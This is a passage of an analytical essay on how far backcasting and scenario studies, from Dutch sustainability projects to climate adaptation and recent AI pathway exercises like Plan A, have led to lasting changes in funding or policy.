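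This contradicts the theories Quist started from, which hold that people are more committed to a plan they helped to shape. He suggests giving a few committed people a lot of influence and having a wider group test their ideas and spread the results. That makes sense if the aim is follow-up. But he points out that participation also has a democratic purpose, and organisers who want public acceptance may have good reason to give everyone a say even if it produces no extra funding. Restricting influence can also make a study worse. The meat study, for example, left out the option of eating less meat, which later mattered more than substitutes.

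Individual learning was not enough to produce lasting effects. Participants in all three studies, including the household study, came to see the problem differently. Quist suggests that higher-order learning may be easier to bring about than researchers assume, or that backcasting may be particularly good at producing it. He also considers that the definition he borrowed may be too generous, since researchers who studied other projects had found far fewer instances. Whichever explanation is right, evaluators can infer little about lasting effects from the fact that participants changed their minds.

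Shared learning did distinguish the cases, and Quist calls it the key to achieving follow-up, but the evidence for this is partly circular. One of his examples is Van Boekel's remark that the meat study had brought together people who saw opportunities and were willing to develop further research. People who agree to do more research together have already begun the follow-up, so their agreement can hardly be a separate cause of it. Loeber's evaluation had also found that the study's fixed objectives held back joint learning at the consumer meetings.

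Following the method was not sufficient either. The household study matched the five steps well but led to very little. In the meat study, the steps were not clearly separated, and the team did its backcasting analysis late, partly by planning forwards. Quist leaves open whether a good match is necessary. He would have needed a study that ignored the method to find out, but he had selected only studies that had completed it.

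Using a single vision may matter less than the table suggests. The land-use idea was one of four from the same workshop, and the programme explored the others in separate studies with different participants. Starting with several visions may therefore do no harm, as long as they do not have to share the same 20 participants. Comparing visions also helped the household participants to learn, and organisers would lose that benefit by choosing one vision at the outset.

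Counting visions involves judgement too. The land-use team drew up two scenarios for Winterswijk, which Quist treated as detailed versions of one vision. If he had counted them separately, one of his successful cases would have had two visions. Supporters of transition management, a Dutch approach to steering long-term change, want to keep several visions rather than one, so as not to close off options. Three cases are not enough to settle that disagreement.

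### Why the cases cannot identify the cause

The problem is easiest to see with just two features, a vision champion and a large budget:

| Vision champion | Large budget | Studies | Lasting effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Meat, land use | Yes |
| Yes | No | None | Unknown |
| No | Yes | None | Unknown |
| No | No | Household | No |

The two middle rows are empty, so the cases can't show which feature matters. Money would look less important if a cheap study with a champion had led to funded programmes, and champions would look more important if an expensive study without a champion had produced no lasting effect.

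With more features the problem grows quickly. At least ten separate the successes from the failure: budget, a single vision, senior backing, a champion, co-funding, a focus on follow-up, high involvement, shared learning, strong guidance and orientation, and membership of the Sustainable Technology Development programme. Suppose that luck plays no part, and that a study has lasting effects exactly when it has every feature on some list. Any list made up of one or more of the ten fits all three cases perfectly, and the number of such lists is:

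2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

If a fourth study with every feature except a champion had lasting effects, it would rule out every list that includes a champion and leave 511. If it had no lasting effects, the 512 lists that include a champion would remain. Each well-chosen study would therefore roughly halve the possibilities, and finding the right list would take nine or ten such studies. In practice, luck also affects whether a study has lasting effects, so it would take many more.

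Some features may also match the outcomes by coincidence. If an irrelevant feature had an even chance of appearing in each study, it would have a one in eight chance of appearing in both successes and not in the failure. Quist used 23 indicators to describe the studies themselves, so two or three irrelevant ones could easily have matched.

But chance alone would not produce such a consistent pattern. The features probably occurred together because they depended on who had commissioned the study. The EU funded the household study as research and would not pay for follow-up. Its organisers concentrated on methods and did not depend on co-funders, and no minister or company director had a stake in the result. The Dutch programme was backed by five ministries, required money from companies and recruited well-known project managers. The comparison may therefore be largely between two commissioning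 bodies.

Quist acknowledges most of this. He writes that his results do not allow him to rank the factors or relate them to each other, and that all of them may be required. He also recommends evaluating more studies. Yet he turns the same factors into guidelines for organisers and singles out shared learning as the key, which in effect ranks it first. The guidelines are reasonable guesses, and most take little effort to follow, but the three cases do not show that following them would produce lasting effects.

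### Money, the programme and the champions

Budget is the most obvious rival explanation. Quist includes it in his written conclusions but leaves it out of his table of factors because he regards a sufficient budget as a necessary condition. The cases give no more reason to consider budget necessary than to consider a champion necessary.

A larger budget also pays for some of the other features. The most heavily involved participants in the two successful studies were largely research groups that the organisers had commissioned, so the organisers had paid for part of the "high involvement". Some groups also contributed unpaid work, which is better evidence of commitment.

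Membership of one programme is another rival explanation. The meat and land-use studies shared an office, a group of supportive ministries and the contacts of Leo Jansen, who recommended the programme's results to the research council NWO. The rough scores that Quist gave to other Dutch studies before his fieldwork provide a partial check, if the 12 with question marks are left out:

| Group | Studies and scores |
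|---|---|
| Sustainable Technology Development programme | Meat alternatives +++, land use +++, chemistry ++(+), city water systems ++, washing +, offices − |
| European household project | Clothing +, food − |
| Agricultural research institutes at Wageningen | Livestock ++(+), crops ++(+) |

Membership of the programme did not guarantee an effect, since the study of sustainable offices scored as badly as the household one. That study presumably had the same ministries behind it, which suggests that senior backing for the programme as a whole was not enough. Membership was not necessary either, since both Wageningen studies scored well without it. This is only weak evidence that membership does not explain everything, because the scores are very rough and follow-up of the Wageningen studies was still under way or only starting.

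The Wageningen studies also suggest that influence over follow-up funding may matter, a feature none of the 14 propositions covers. One large research organisation ran these studies and strongly influenced funding for follow-up projects, whereas the household team had to persuade outside juries. An organisation that can fund the follow-up to its own study has less need of a champion or a successful grant application. This ability could matter more than several of the features Quist tested.

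It is unclear whether champions caused the lasting effects, because a study can also lack a champion as a result of failing. Some participants in the household study took the lead on funding proposals, but according to Quist they did not become champions after the proposals were rejected. If one of the proposals had won €450,000, its leader would probably have kept promoting the idea, and Quist might well have counted that person as a champion.

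This cannot be the whole explanation. Hans Linsen was managing the meat study, and Oskar de Kuijer was building a network for the land-use study, before there was any significant follow-up. The organisers had recruited Linsen partly for his contacts in the food industry. Such people probably helped, and success probably also kept them involved for longer.

### Events outside the studies

Some obstacles to follow-up were unrelated to the studies' design. Takeovers removed Boekos and Atag, and swine fever helped stop the pig stable planned near Winterswijk. A supermarket price war delayed DSM's mould-protein ingredient, which European safety rules for new foods had already made slower and more expensive to develop.

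It also helped that NWO's board happened to want an environmental research programme while the meat study was under way, and that Habiforum, the Dutch land-use programme, paid for some of the later work in other regions. The law on reorganising livestock areas helped multiple land use by giving Winterswijk an occasion to put it into a plan, but also hindered it by encouraging planners to keep farming and nature apart.

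In the household case, Quist found no helpful events of this sort from outside the food system. The study may have been unlucky, but its participants had some opportunities, since funding programmes were open to them and they applied to two. Quist lists the rejection of their proposals as another external factor that held back follow-up. But the rejections are a large part of what he is trying to explain, so they cannot be an independent explanation.

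The successful studies were less vulnerable to losing a partner because they had led to more follow-up activities. Quist grouped these into five clusters for each study, with different people and sources of funding. Profetas, the research programme that followed the meat study, continued after Boekos and two other companies left. In the household case, Boekos had been a main partner in two of the three proposals, and after the takeover it was no longer there to try again.

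Most of the money in these clusters came from the government, through research councils, innovation schemes and ministry budgets. Quist thinks most of the activities would not have happened without it, or would have happened only on a very small scale. Companies spent heavily only once they had decided to develop and launch a product, which none did in the land-use case.

### Follow-up money for each euro spent

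Dividing follow-up funding by a study's cost gives a rough idea of how much activity the study set off. For the meat study, Quist estimates €1.5 million for Profetas, €5–10 million for business development, and less than €500,000 each for the activities of the environment ministry and of public interest groups. For the land-use study, he estimates €5–10 million for the Winterswijk programme, €2–5 million for its spin-off, €1–2 million for planning in other regions, and less than €500,000 for other research. The narrower count below includes only the main programme that followed each study.

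| Study | Cost | Everything Quist estimates | Per euro of cost | Main programme only | Per euro of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat alternatives | €2 million | €6.5–12.5 million | €3.25–6.25 | €1.3–1.5 million | €0.65–0.75 |
| Land use | €2 million | €8–17.5 million | €4.00–8.75 | €6.7–8.8 million | €3.35–4.40 |
| Household food | €0.1–0.2 million | Under €0.2 million, mostly working time | Under €2 | None | €0 |

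The choice of what to include affects the ratios more than any difference in how the studies were run. The wide count for the meat study includes Campina's meat substitute Valess, which probably had nothing to do with the study, and several million euros for tests in canteens, which are only weakly linked to it. For the land-use study, Quist's estimates exclude the government's €300 million for the Noordwaard flood area. Including it would raise the ratio to more than €150 for every euro.

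All of these are gross amounts, and the net amounts are much smaller. Profetas probably increased Dutch research spending by 10 to 25% of its own budget, which would mean the meat study brought in about 7 to 19 cents of new research money per euro. Subtracting the agriculture ministry's existing research money leaves €5.0–7.1 million for the Winterswijk programme, or about €2.50 to €3.60 per euro. Those amounts still include the cost of the province's existing staff.

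The land-use study does better on the narrow count, but it did not necessarily achieve more. Its main programme included work in the fields, provincial coordination and publicity, which all cost money, while Profetas was almost entirely academic research. Most of the Winterswijk projects stalled or stayed small.

Follow-up money is a cost to whoever pays it, so the ratio does not measure return on investment. A high ratio shows that people spent money because of the study, or at least on the same subject. A study that led to one cheap change in a rule could be worth far more than one with a ratio of eight.

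### Still niches after ten years

In autumn 2006, Quist presented his findings to researchers and policymakers. An environment ministry official objected that the results after eight years were too limited, given that the two larger studies had cost about €2 million each.

Quist replied in his thesis that a major purpose of the programme had been to build up knowledge for sustainable alternatives, which it had done to some extent. He added that nobody should expect a whole system to change by itself after a small budget has run out, and he wanted the government to support new products on the market as well as research. This is a fair defence of the programme as research. But he partly concedes the official's point, because the studies had produced knowledge and pilots while the system they were meant to change had stayed much the same.

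Quist concludes that even the successful studies had led only to niches. These are small protected areas of activity, such as pilots and research programmes, in which an alternative to the dominant system can develop. In his thesis, he describes them as first steps that do not guarantee the intended change over the next 30 to 40 years.

After ten years, one would expect to see a niche whether or not a vision eventually comes true. Quist notes that margarine went on sale in 1869 but took more than half a century and the Second World War to really displace butter in the Netherlands. Thirty years after the study ended, meat alternatives are still a niche, at about 4% of pre-packaged meat sales.

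## What follow-ups of other backcasting and scenario studies found

Researchers have published hundreds of papers on backcasting but very few evaluations of its later effects. In May 2023 Kishita and colleagues searched the academic database Scopus and counted 753 papers from 1973 to 2022 with "backcasting" or "back-casting" in the title, abstract or keywords. They gave three examples of the few attempts to compare studies systematically, and Quist was an author of two.

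The count is a poor measure of how many studies exist. Some of the papers are about methods, and one project can produce several papers. Statisticians also use "backcasting" to mean estimating missing past values, so a few papers may not be about planning. But the search probably missed energy studies that used the older name "soft energy paths". Even if only one paper in ten reported a separate completed study, there would be about 75 studies, and Quist traced the effects of three.

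Few evaluations exist, so researchers rely heavily on the same one. Pesch and Quist wrote in 2010 that backcasting studies had promising effects, citing only Quist's own thesis. They added that nobody had yet examined whether backcasting corrects the short-term thinking of governments and companies, which is one of the main reasons for using it.

### What early evaluations could see

Before Quist, evaluators such as Loeber mostly asked what participants had learned. In a 2004 thesis, Van de Kerkhof studied participation and learning in COOL, a dialogue about long-term Dutch climate policy that used backcasting. Evaluations like these can show the second level of effect, changed views, but they are done too early to show whether anyone changed a budget or a rule.

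Coenen's three-year evaluation of the Dutch technology programme, in 2000, could record some follow-up funding but came too early to show what would last. Most of the setbacks at DSM, in the ministries and around Winterswijk came later, so an evaluator in 2000 could easily have been too optimistic about companies and ministries. The timing mattered less for research, since Profetas ran to its planned end.

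### Ten studies of climate adaptation

*Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning* (Van der Voorn, Quist and colleagues, 2023) compared ten studies in Africa, Europe and North America, most of them about water or flooding. Van der Voorn's doctoral thesis, *Backcasting for Transformative Water Management* (2023), reprints the article as a chapter.

The authors asked whether official decision-makers had used each study's results, whether anyone had carried out follow-up, and whether there had been wider spin-off in research, society or policy. They answered yes or no and gave examples, but did not add up money or estimate what would have happened without the study. They chose studies that members of their own team had worked on, and whoever knew a study best assessed it from reports, articles and project documents.

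| Study | Years | Started by | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa: water strategy for the Breede-Overberg area | 2009–10 | Government | The minister endorsed it in 2011, with powers and money to carry it out |
| Netherlands: Rhine-Meuse estuary | 2010–11 | Government | It fed into official decisions; the government coordinated follow-up in 2015 |
| Sweden: obstacles to adaptation in two municipalities | 2013 | Researchers | It entered formal decision-making but had no significant impact |
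| Sweden: forests | 2014 | Researchers | Mainly an academic paper, with some local spin-off |
| Britain: transport emissions in London | 2007–09 | Researchers | No direct official use; more research by the Department for Transport |
| United States: water in New Orleans | 2010 | A private think tank | Partnerships and publicity; little official use and little money |
| Canada: flooding in Delta, British Columbia | 2005–08 | Government and researchers | Political leaders became more aware; no use in formal decisions |
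| Netherlands: the Overijsselse Vecht river | 2017–19 | Researchers | No use in formal decisions |
| Europe: fresh water up to 2050 | 2006–11 | Researchers | Later research projects reused the scenarios |
| Europe: nine local water studies and one for the Baltic | 2009–10 | Researchers | More research, mostly academic |

The studies had very different amounts of time to show effects. The Canadian study ended about 15 years before the article appeared, and the Overijsselse Vecht study ended only four years before it.

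Only the South African study and the Dutch estuary study had what the authors call significant impact. The ten studies were not a random sample of backcasting studies, and the two European water studies belonged to the same project. Even in a random sample of ten, two successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 6% to 51% (a 95% confidence interval). Van der Voorn also lists the estuary study among those that developed visions without explicitly calling the work backcasting, so the South African study is the only success that is clearly a backcasting study.

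Both successful studies contributed to plans that governments were preparing anyway. In South Africa, the regional water agency used backcasting to write its management strategy. It held open meetings in six zones and prepared poor black farmers and others to take part, as the National Water Act of 1998 required. Without backcasting, the agency would presumably have written its strategy another way, and the minister could still have endorsed and funded it. Backcasting probably affected what the strategy contained and who supported it, and the same goes for the Winterswijk land-use plan.

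The authors conclude that use in formal decisions increases a study's impact. This is partly circular, since they counted such use as impact. The Swedish study of two municipalities is more informative because its results did enter formal decision-making, but the authors still found no significant impact.

### What the ten studies add to Quist's three

Three of the ten studies had a commissioner, a person or body that had authorised the study and wanted its results. They were the two successes and the Swedish study of municipalities. If commissioners made no difference, the chance that both successes would be among those three is:

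3/10 × 2/9 ≈ 7%

This is modest evidence for what Quist calls institutional protection. But a commissioner often has a decision to make, and a pending decision may matter more than a senior supporter. The ten studies can't separate the two effects. The comparison's agreement with Quist also isn't independent, because he co-wrote it and its framework builds on his.

The Canadian study shows that involving a government at the start is also not enough. The study was meant to help Delta, a low-lying municipality, revise its flood strategy. Researchers and local people developed four visions and illustrated them with computer-generated images of the area. The images made an impression on political leaders, and the neighbouring city of Surrey later had a similar study, but Delta did not use the results in its formal decisions.

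A large budget looks less important in this comparison than it did in Quist's cases. The two European water studies were the most expensive of the ten, at over €1 million, but nearly all their documented effects were academic. All of Quist's expensive studies had senior backing, so these two provide some of the missing evidence on expensive studies without it. They suggest that a well-funded study with no commissioner mostly leads to more research.

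The South African study also weakens the case for limiting participants' influence. It had the widest mix of participants and gave them the most influence. The household study in Quist's comparison gave everyone influence but had the least effect, so it probably failed for other reasons, such as having no one with a budget who wanted its results. The number of visions also mattered less than Quist's cases suggested, since the South African study had one and the Dutch estuary study had several.

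Van der Voorn and colleagues recommend more advanced modelling, mainly to deal with uncertainty about the climate. Six of the ten studies used advanced models. One of those six had significant impact, and so did one of the other four. Better models may well improve the analysis, but these results don't suggest that governments are more likely to use it.

*Advancing backcasting for transformative water management* (Van der Voorn, Quist and Loorbach, 2026) has since proposed nine principles for using backcasting in water management, based on recent research on the method and on large-scale adaptation. The principles are reasonable to try, but two successes in ten are too few to test nine principles, so researchers would have to follow up new studies that applied them to learn whether they increase later effects.

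### Low-carbon studies for governments

The London study looked at how the city could cut transport emissions by 60% between 1990 and 2025, and by 80% by 2050. The researchers combined expert workshops with a transport model and a simulation game for trying out policy packages. According to van der Voorn, the results influenced research around London's transport strategy, and the Department for Transport carried out further research. Planners and consultants also took up some of the work. This probably reaches the fourth level of effect, a funded programme, but no documented decision about a road, a fare or a railway line changed because of the study.

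Finland's prime minister's office carried out a backcasting exercise on low emissions by 2050. Heinonen and Lauttamäki (2012), in *Backcasting scenarios for Finland 2050 of low emissions*, judged the method useful for making policy and thought that success depended on choosing the right experts. They also noted that published accounts of backcasting in policymaking were quite rare. Their article describes how the exercise worked and what it produced, but showing that it changed Finnish policy would require a separate study of what ministers did with the results.

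Kishita and colleagues cite local backcasting projects with citizens in Sweden, Canada and Japan as examples of participation. These examples show how far the method has spread, but not whether councils or ministries acted on the results.

The effects of backcasting are particularly hard to detect in national climate policy. Governments set long-term emission targets under pressure from international agreements, scientific advisers and voters, and a low-carbon backcast usually starts from a target already under discussion. A government's later adoption of that target is therefore almost no evidence that the backcast influenced the decision.

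### A backcast and four scenarios in Limburg

*Foresight in Hindsight* (Van Holsteijn, 2019) is a rare comparison of backcasting with exploratory scenarios. It traced one study of each kind in the Dutch province of Limburg more than ten years later, using 21 interviews and the policy documents that followed.

The backcasting study covered Parkstad, a group of municipalities around Heerlen. In 2001 local administrators concluded that the region lacked a clear direction. ICIS, a research institute at Maastricht University, selected a core group of policymakers and people from local organisations, who developed a vision for 2030. Their 2003 report contained action points in seven policy areas and a short-term agenda.

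The vision influenced some of these areas, especially housing, tourism and culture, though interviewees disagreed about how much. They agreed that it had little influence on the region's overall direction. Policy documents referred to the report in the first few years but stopped within six years. Interviewees blamed abstract action points, conflicting political interests, a lack of investment and the arrival of new people who did not know or consider the vision.

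The provincial government's 2006 exploratory study described four possible futures for Limburg, which differed in how global the economy became and how much people valued solidarity over efficiency. The government wrote that the study would be useful for three policy documents, but only one of them mentioned it, and several interviewees said even this use was very indirect. The main benefit was that a small group of people thought more about the future and had better-structured discussions. Officials found four scenarios hard to remember and harder to turn into measures. Some trends later moved outside the range the scenarios covered.

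Van Holsteijn concludes that backcasting may suit regional policymaking better than scenarios because it connects a vision to specific measures. This is plausible, but the two studies also differed in how much demand there was for them. Parkstad's administrators had said they needed a direction, whereas the province never made its scenario report official. Scenarios that a council had asked for might have done as well as the backcast.

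The article is based on a master's thesis at ICIS, the institute that had run the Parkstad process. That link could have biased the article toward the backcast, although the findings are not very favorable.

### Direct and indirect use in Brittany

Governments can use a study directly, by putting its results into a plan, budget or rule, or indirectly, when it changes how officials think about a problem or whom they talk to. Direct use leaves better evidence, but a follow-up of land-use scenarios in Brittany shows that direct use can still change very little in practice.

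In 2003 the body that plans water management for the Blavet river basin asked for a study of the basin's future. Researchers and local people produced scenarios of land use in 2020 for a 1,320-hectare farming area where nitrate from farms had polluted the water for decades. Three scenarios were backcasts. In two, the area met its water-quality targets, either through heavy spending or because farms disappeared. In the third, farmers switched to energy crops and the water got much worse. Three other scenarios started from the present and explored how farmers might respond to changes in European subsidies.

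*Contributions of local LUCC spatially explicit scenarios for water management* (Rigo, Martin and colleagues, 2022) reports follow-up interviews, held around 2020, with eight local people, including farmers, planners and agricultural advisers. Six knew the study. Three who had worked on the basin's 2007 water plan said the scenarios had helped them choose a strategy and decide which areas needed attention first. This was what the planners had wanted from the study, and it counts as a changed decision, the fifth level of effect.

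But nobody put the resulting planning documents into practice. One interviewee blamed the 2014 local elections, which replaced the members of the water commission with people who did not necessarily want to carry out the plan. That could explain why little happened after 2014, but not why little happened in the seven years before. Responsibility for water later moved to other local authorities, and the area's water was improving anyway, so planners turned to other problems.

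Most interviewees who knew the study also reported indirect effects. Five said it had encouraged people to consider farming, landscape and water together. One interviewee described the use of maps in daily work as another effect, but was not sure how much the scenarios had contributed, because advisers were starting to use maps at about the same time. Members of the planning body thought the scenarios had helped them agree on a shared future, but the people who had to carry out the plans disagreed.

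Interviewees remembered the backcasts and the other scenarios as a single study, so Rigo and colleagues generally could not separate their effects, with one partial exception. The backcasts had included outsiders, such as hunting companies, who made money from land that farmers neglected, and farmers reacted strongly to this. An interviewee recalled that years later, when start-ups began to use local woodland, farmers mentioned the hunting companies again while setting up a group to manage such land themselves. This is unusually specific evidence that a backcast influenced people's thinking, though it depends on one person's memory.

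The scenarios influenced the plan but did not predict the future well. Rigo and colleagues compared the subsidy scenarios with the actual pattern of land use and found agreement of 0.10 to 0.14, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The agreement was low partly because the scenarios left out a European payment for grassland that began in 2015. Evaluators should therefore not judge a study's influence by how closely its scenarios matched what happened.

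One of the authors, Thomas Houet, had built the scenarios. Interviewees may have been more generous to a team that included him, although they still said the plans had come to nothing.

### National foresight programmes

Foresight is a broader term than backcasting and covers organised discussion of possible futures meant to inform present decisions. National foresight programmes often involve hundreds of people and have better access to ministers than a single backcasting study, so one might expect their effects on policy to be easier to see.

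*The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* (Havas, Schartinger and Weber, 2010) reviewed four evaluations of such programmes. The evaluators reported three years after the programme ended in Hungary, one year after it ended in Malta and Sweden, and while it was still running in Britain. These periods are much shorter than in Quist's research, and Havas and colleagues warn that effects on policy can take longer to appear.

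The clearest direct use came from a British project on floods and coastal defence. The environment ministry, Defra, sponsored the project and relied heavily on it for its long-term flood strategy. The Treasury also stressed the project's contribution to the 2004 spending review, which kept flood funding at the high level set in 2002. This evidence is strong because it comes partly from the department that controlled the money, rather than from the people who ran the project. But the Treasury had already raised the funding, so at most the project helped to protect it.

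Other projects in the same British programme had weaker effects. One on uses of the electromagnetic spectrum influenced calls for research proposals, but fewer researchers responded than expected. One on online crime contributed to a government strategy on information security, but some interviewees thought a change of minister had limited the project's influence. Across the programme, public bodies mostly added subjects to existing research programmes instead of creating new programmes. All the projects had the same central organisers, so the flood project probably owed much of its success to its sponsoring ministry, which had to write a strategy and defend a budget.

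Nearly everyone in the Swedish programme enjoyed it and learned from it, and many made useful contacts. It had less opportunity to influence policy, though, because the government already had plenty of other advice. Participants in the household food study were also satisfied, but little followed from it.

The organisers of one pilot project in Malta set five success criteria in advance, so they could not choose a definition of success afterwards. The evaluators found that the project had met the criteria. The main policy result was an updated strategy for research and innovation, but the government had other reasons to update it because Malta was preparing to join the European Union.

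Havas and colleagues had much less evidence on indirect effects. For instance, very little was known about whether participants stayed in touch after a project ended. In Britain, the survival of the new networks seemed to depend largely on continued funding. Most of the follow-up Quist found in his cases also depended on public money.

A broader survey, Riedy's *The influence of futures work on public policy and sustainability* (2009), reached a gloomier conclusion. It used a worldwide scan of published work on the future from the State of Play in the Futures Field project. Riedy called the influence of this work "disappointing", with some qualified successes in science and technology foresight, in getting sustainability onto the public agenda and in small local initiatives. The scan covered a great deal of material in little depth and relied heavily on public documents, so it would have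 missed cases where a minister read a report and changed a policy without saying so publicly.

### Tests of scenario planning

None of these follow-ups compared organisations that had used a study with similar organisations that had not. A few researchers have tried something closer to this comparison with exploratory scenarios, usually called "scenario planning".

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 publications and found little compelling evidence for the large claims people often make about scenarios. Only one of the studies it covered, by Phelps and colleagues (2001), had measured how scenario planning affected organisations' performance. That study looked at two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, and found that companies using scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital.

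That result is encouraging but could easily be misleading. Profitable companies can afford planning staff, so profits may lead to scenario planning rather than the reverse. Well-managed companies may also be more likely both to use scenarios and to make money. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare how profits changed after some companies took up scenario planning with how they changed over the same period at similar companies that did not.

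Chermack and colleagues (2006) measured individuals before and after a scenario project. On average, participants rated their own conversation and communication skills higher afterwards. This may reflect real learning, but people who have just put time into a project may rate themselves higher anyway. Better conversation is also at most an early step towards a changed decision. Workshops at a Californian water agency got somewhat closer to decisions. Managers understood the challenges of climate change better afterwards and changed their views on how to respond, though this is still the second level of effect.

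The agency found no study that had checked whether scenarios lead organisations to choose robust strategies, a central promise of scenario planning. Robust strategies work reasonably well across many different futures. Checking this would require following organisations that used scenarios for years to see whether they coped better with events than others. Chermack had called for long-term tracking of companies in 2005, but such evidence was still scarce when the agency published its review four years later.

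Axel Volkery managed the agency's review and Teresa Ribeiro guided its publication. They also published an article on the subject in 2009, which Rigo and colleagues list among the works calling for empirical checks on whether scenarios affect public decisions. The article and the review should not count as fully independent findings, because Volkery and Ribeiro worked on both and both date from the same year.

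Rigo and colleagues cite a 2015 evaluation of 23 participatory scenario projects by Oteros-Rozas and colleagues. It found several indirect benefits but had difficulty showing any direct effect on how people managed land or nature. The sample is larger than Quist's or van der Voorn's, and the result supports Quist's finding that participants' learning is much easier to detect than a changed decision.

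### How project teams shape the record

Nearly everyone who has traced backcasting studies over a long period had some connection to them, including Quist, van der Voorn's team and Houet. The same is true of adaptive pathways, a related method in which planners map out possible measures over time and decide when to switch between them. Haasnoot (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, reported that the method was widely used and moving from theory to practice. Haasnoot helped develop the method, and the paper's conclusions draw partly on its authors' own experience.

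Van der Voorn's team found limited or moderate impact in eight of its ten studies, so insiders have not simply praised their own work. The larger problem is probably that studies leading to nothing are less likely to be evaluated, because their staff move on and their websites disappear. A study that led to a research programme is easier to trace because people still work on the subject, keep the documents and answer emails.

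An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 10 out of 100 studies have lasting effects, and that evaluators can trace 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. They would then examine 8 successes and 18 failures, and the apparent success rate would be:

8 / (8 + 18) ≈ 31%

That is three times the true rate, even if every evaluator is completely honest.

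The 753 published papers contain many visions and recommendations but little information about later effects, good or bad, presumably because most teams write their articles while they still have project money, before anyone can know what will follow. A team also has little reason to write a second article ten years later if its study led to nothing.

Harmful effects are even easier to miss. A 2022 review by Nalau and Cobb, which van der Voorn summarises, covered exercises in which people imagined how their communities might adapt to climate change. When the exercises extended beyond participants' own lifetimes, some people became more anxious, and some saw less need to adapt. An evaluator who lists only follow-up projects would record such an exercise as having had no effect.

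The academic record could also understate what backcasting achieves. A company or ministry that orders a study for its own use need not publish it and may prefer to keep it private. Both successes among the ten climate studies came from governments that were preparing a plan, while the six that researchers started had no significant impact. If commissioned studies are more influential and less often published, academic journals mostly contain the kind of study least likely to change a decision. Evaluators could check this by asking a few ministries and consultancies for every backcasting study they ordered or ran in a given year, including those nobody wrote up.

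## What AI pathway exercises have changed so far

No one has yet shown that an AI pathway exercise changed a law, a public budget or a company's policy. These exercises describe a desired future with advanced AI and the steps to reach it. They are only a few years old, and hardly anyone has traced their effects. *AI 2027*, the scenario best known for reaching a senior politician, is a forecast rather than a pathway exercise.

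### Which exercises are backcasts

The clearest backcast was a 2022 contest in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, offered up to $100,000 in prizes for visions of a good future with AI. According to *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose joint team came second, entrants had to imagine a hopeful world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from 2045. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Entrants then wrote a detailed timeline of how their world had come about and stories about daily life in it.

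AI Pathways, from the Foresight Institute, another nonprofit, is a partial backcast. Its authors interviewed experts and mapped two futures for 2035, with milestones and obstacles. In one, people rely on powerful but controllable AI tools. In the other, they favour decentralised and defensive technologies. But the institute did not choose between the two, and its announcement, *Two new AI futures mapped out*, calls them starting points for critique, "not predictions or endorsements". (Metaculus, a forecasting site, and the Future of Life Institute had earlier used the name "AI Pathways" for an unrelated workshop. As *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* explains, forecasters and specialists there looked for the policies that would most reduce the risk from AI, starting from a range of plausible scenarios.)

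The most ambitious exercise is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. *AI 2040* estimates that it would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

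Plan A starts from a future its authors want, but much of its reasoning runs forwards. It recommends policies and then predicts what would follow from them. It calls this "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which a policy works and seeing where the story stops being plausible. Plan A is still close enough to count as backcasting, since many backcasters also plan forwards with the goal in mind.

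The same group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), had a different purpose. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, without aiming for a particular one. They later added a more hopeful ending, but said that their goal was predictive accuracy and that they were not recommending anything.

| Exercise | Question it starts from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
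| Worldbuilding contest | How did a good world with AGI in 2045 come about? | Backcast |
| AI Pathways (Foresight Institute) | What would it take to reach either of two futures by 2035? | Partial backcast |
| Plan A | What should governments do so that superintelligence goes well? | Backcast with forecast effects |
| *AI 2027* | What will probably happen? | Forecast |
| British government's AI 2030 scenarios | What could happen by 2030? | Exploratory scenarios |
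| Crisis games and war games | How would officials or companies react? | Simulation |

### What followed the contest and AI Pathways

The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest attracted about 150 entries, from which the institute picked 20 finalists, according to *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* by Wagner, a contestant. On its *Worldbuilding competition* page, the institute said it hoped the winners' detailed roadmaps would "inspire real-world initiatives" to steer technology in a good direction.

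The best-documented follow-up is a podcast series in which the institute explored the eight winning entries (*FLI podcast series "Imagine A World"*). Because the institute made the series itself, it publicizes the visions but does not show that anyone else acted on them. On this evidence, the contest remains at the first level of effect, report only.

Entrants may have started projects or changed careers because of the contest, but nobody seems to have asked them. There are reasons to expect little effect, however. The prize fund was about as large as the lower figure for the Dutch household food study's budget, and the two designs had similar weaknesses. The eight winning teams each described a different future, and no ministry or company had asked for any of them. The prizes rewarded finishing a vision, so a team that wanted to carry one out had to find money elsewhere.

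AI Pathways also appears to have got no further than the first level. The organisers worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about key milestones and offered $5,000 in prizes for comments. The questions will make it easier to see whether events move towards either future, but they can't show whether the scenarios contributed, because a milestone that forecasters already thought likely would probably have happened anyway.

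### Plan A after five months

Plan A took much more work. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI 2040*, the post announcing it, that it had taken most of their time for a year. If each of the six authors spent half a year on it, the total was three person-years. They also drew on tabletop exercises, experts at leading AI companies and discussions with policymakers, so some officials knew of the ideas before publication.

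Axios' *First look* (2026) covered Plan A on the day it came out, and Lawfare, a law and national security publication, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of Plan A and the project's executive director, for a podcast. Zvi Mowshowitz collected responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* and found that the loudest objection was that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no reason to make large sacrifices to delay it.

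The Dutch studies mostly avoided the difficulty this objection raises. Participants in the meat study could doubt that novel foods would replace 40% of meat and still see a business opportunity in them. But a reader who rejects Plan A's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 has little reason to want most of its policies.

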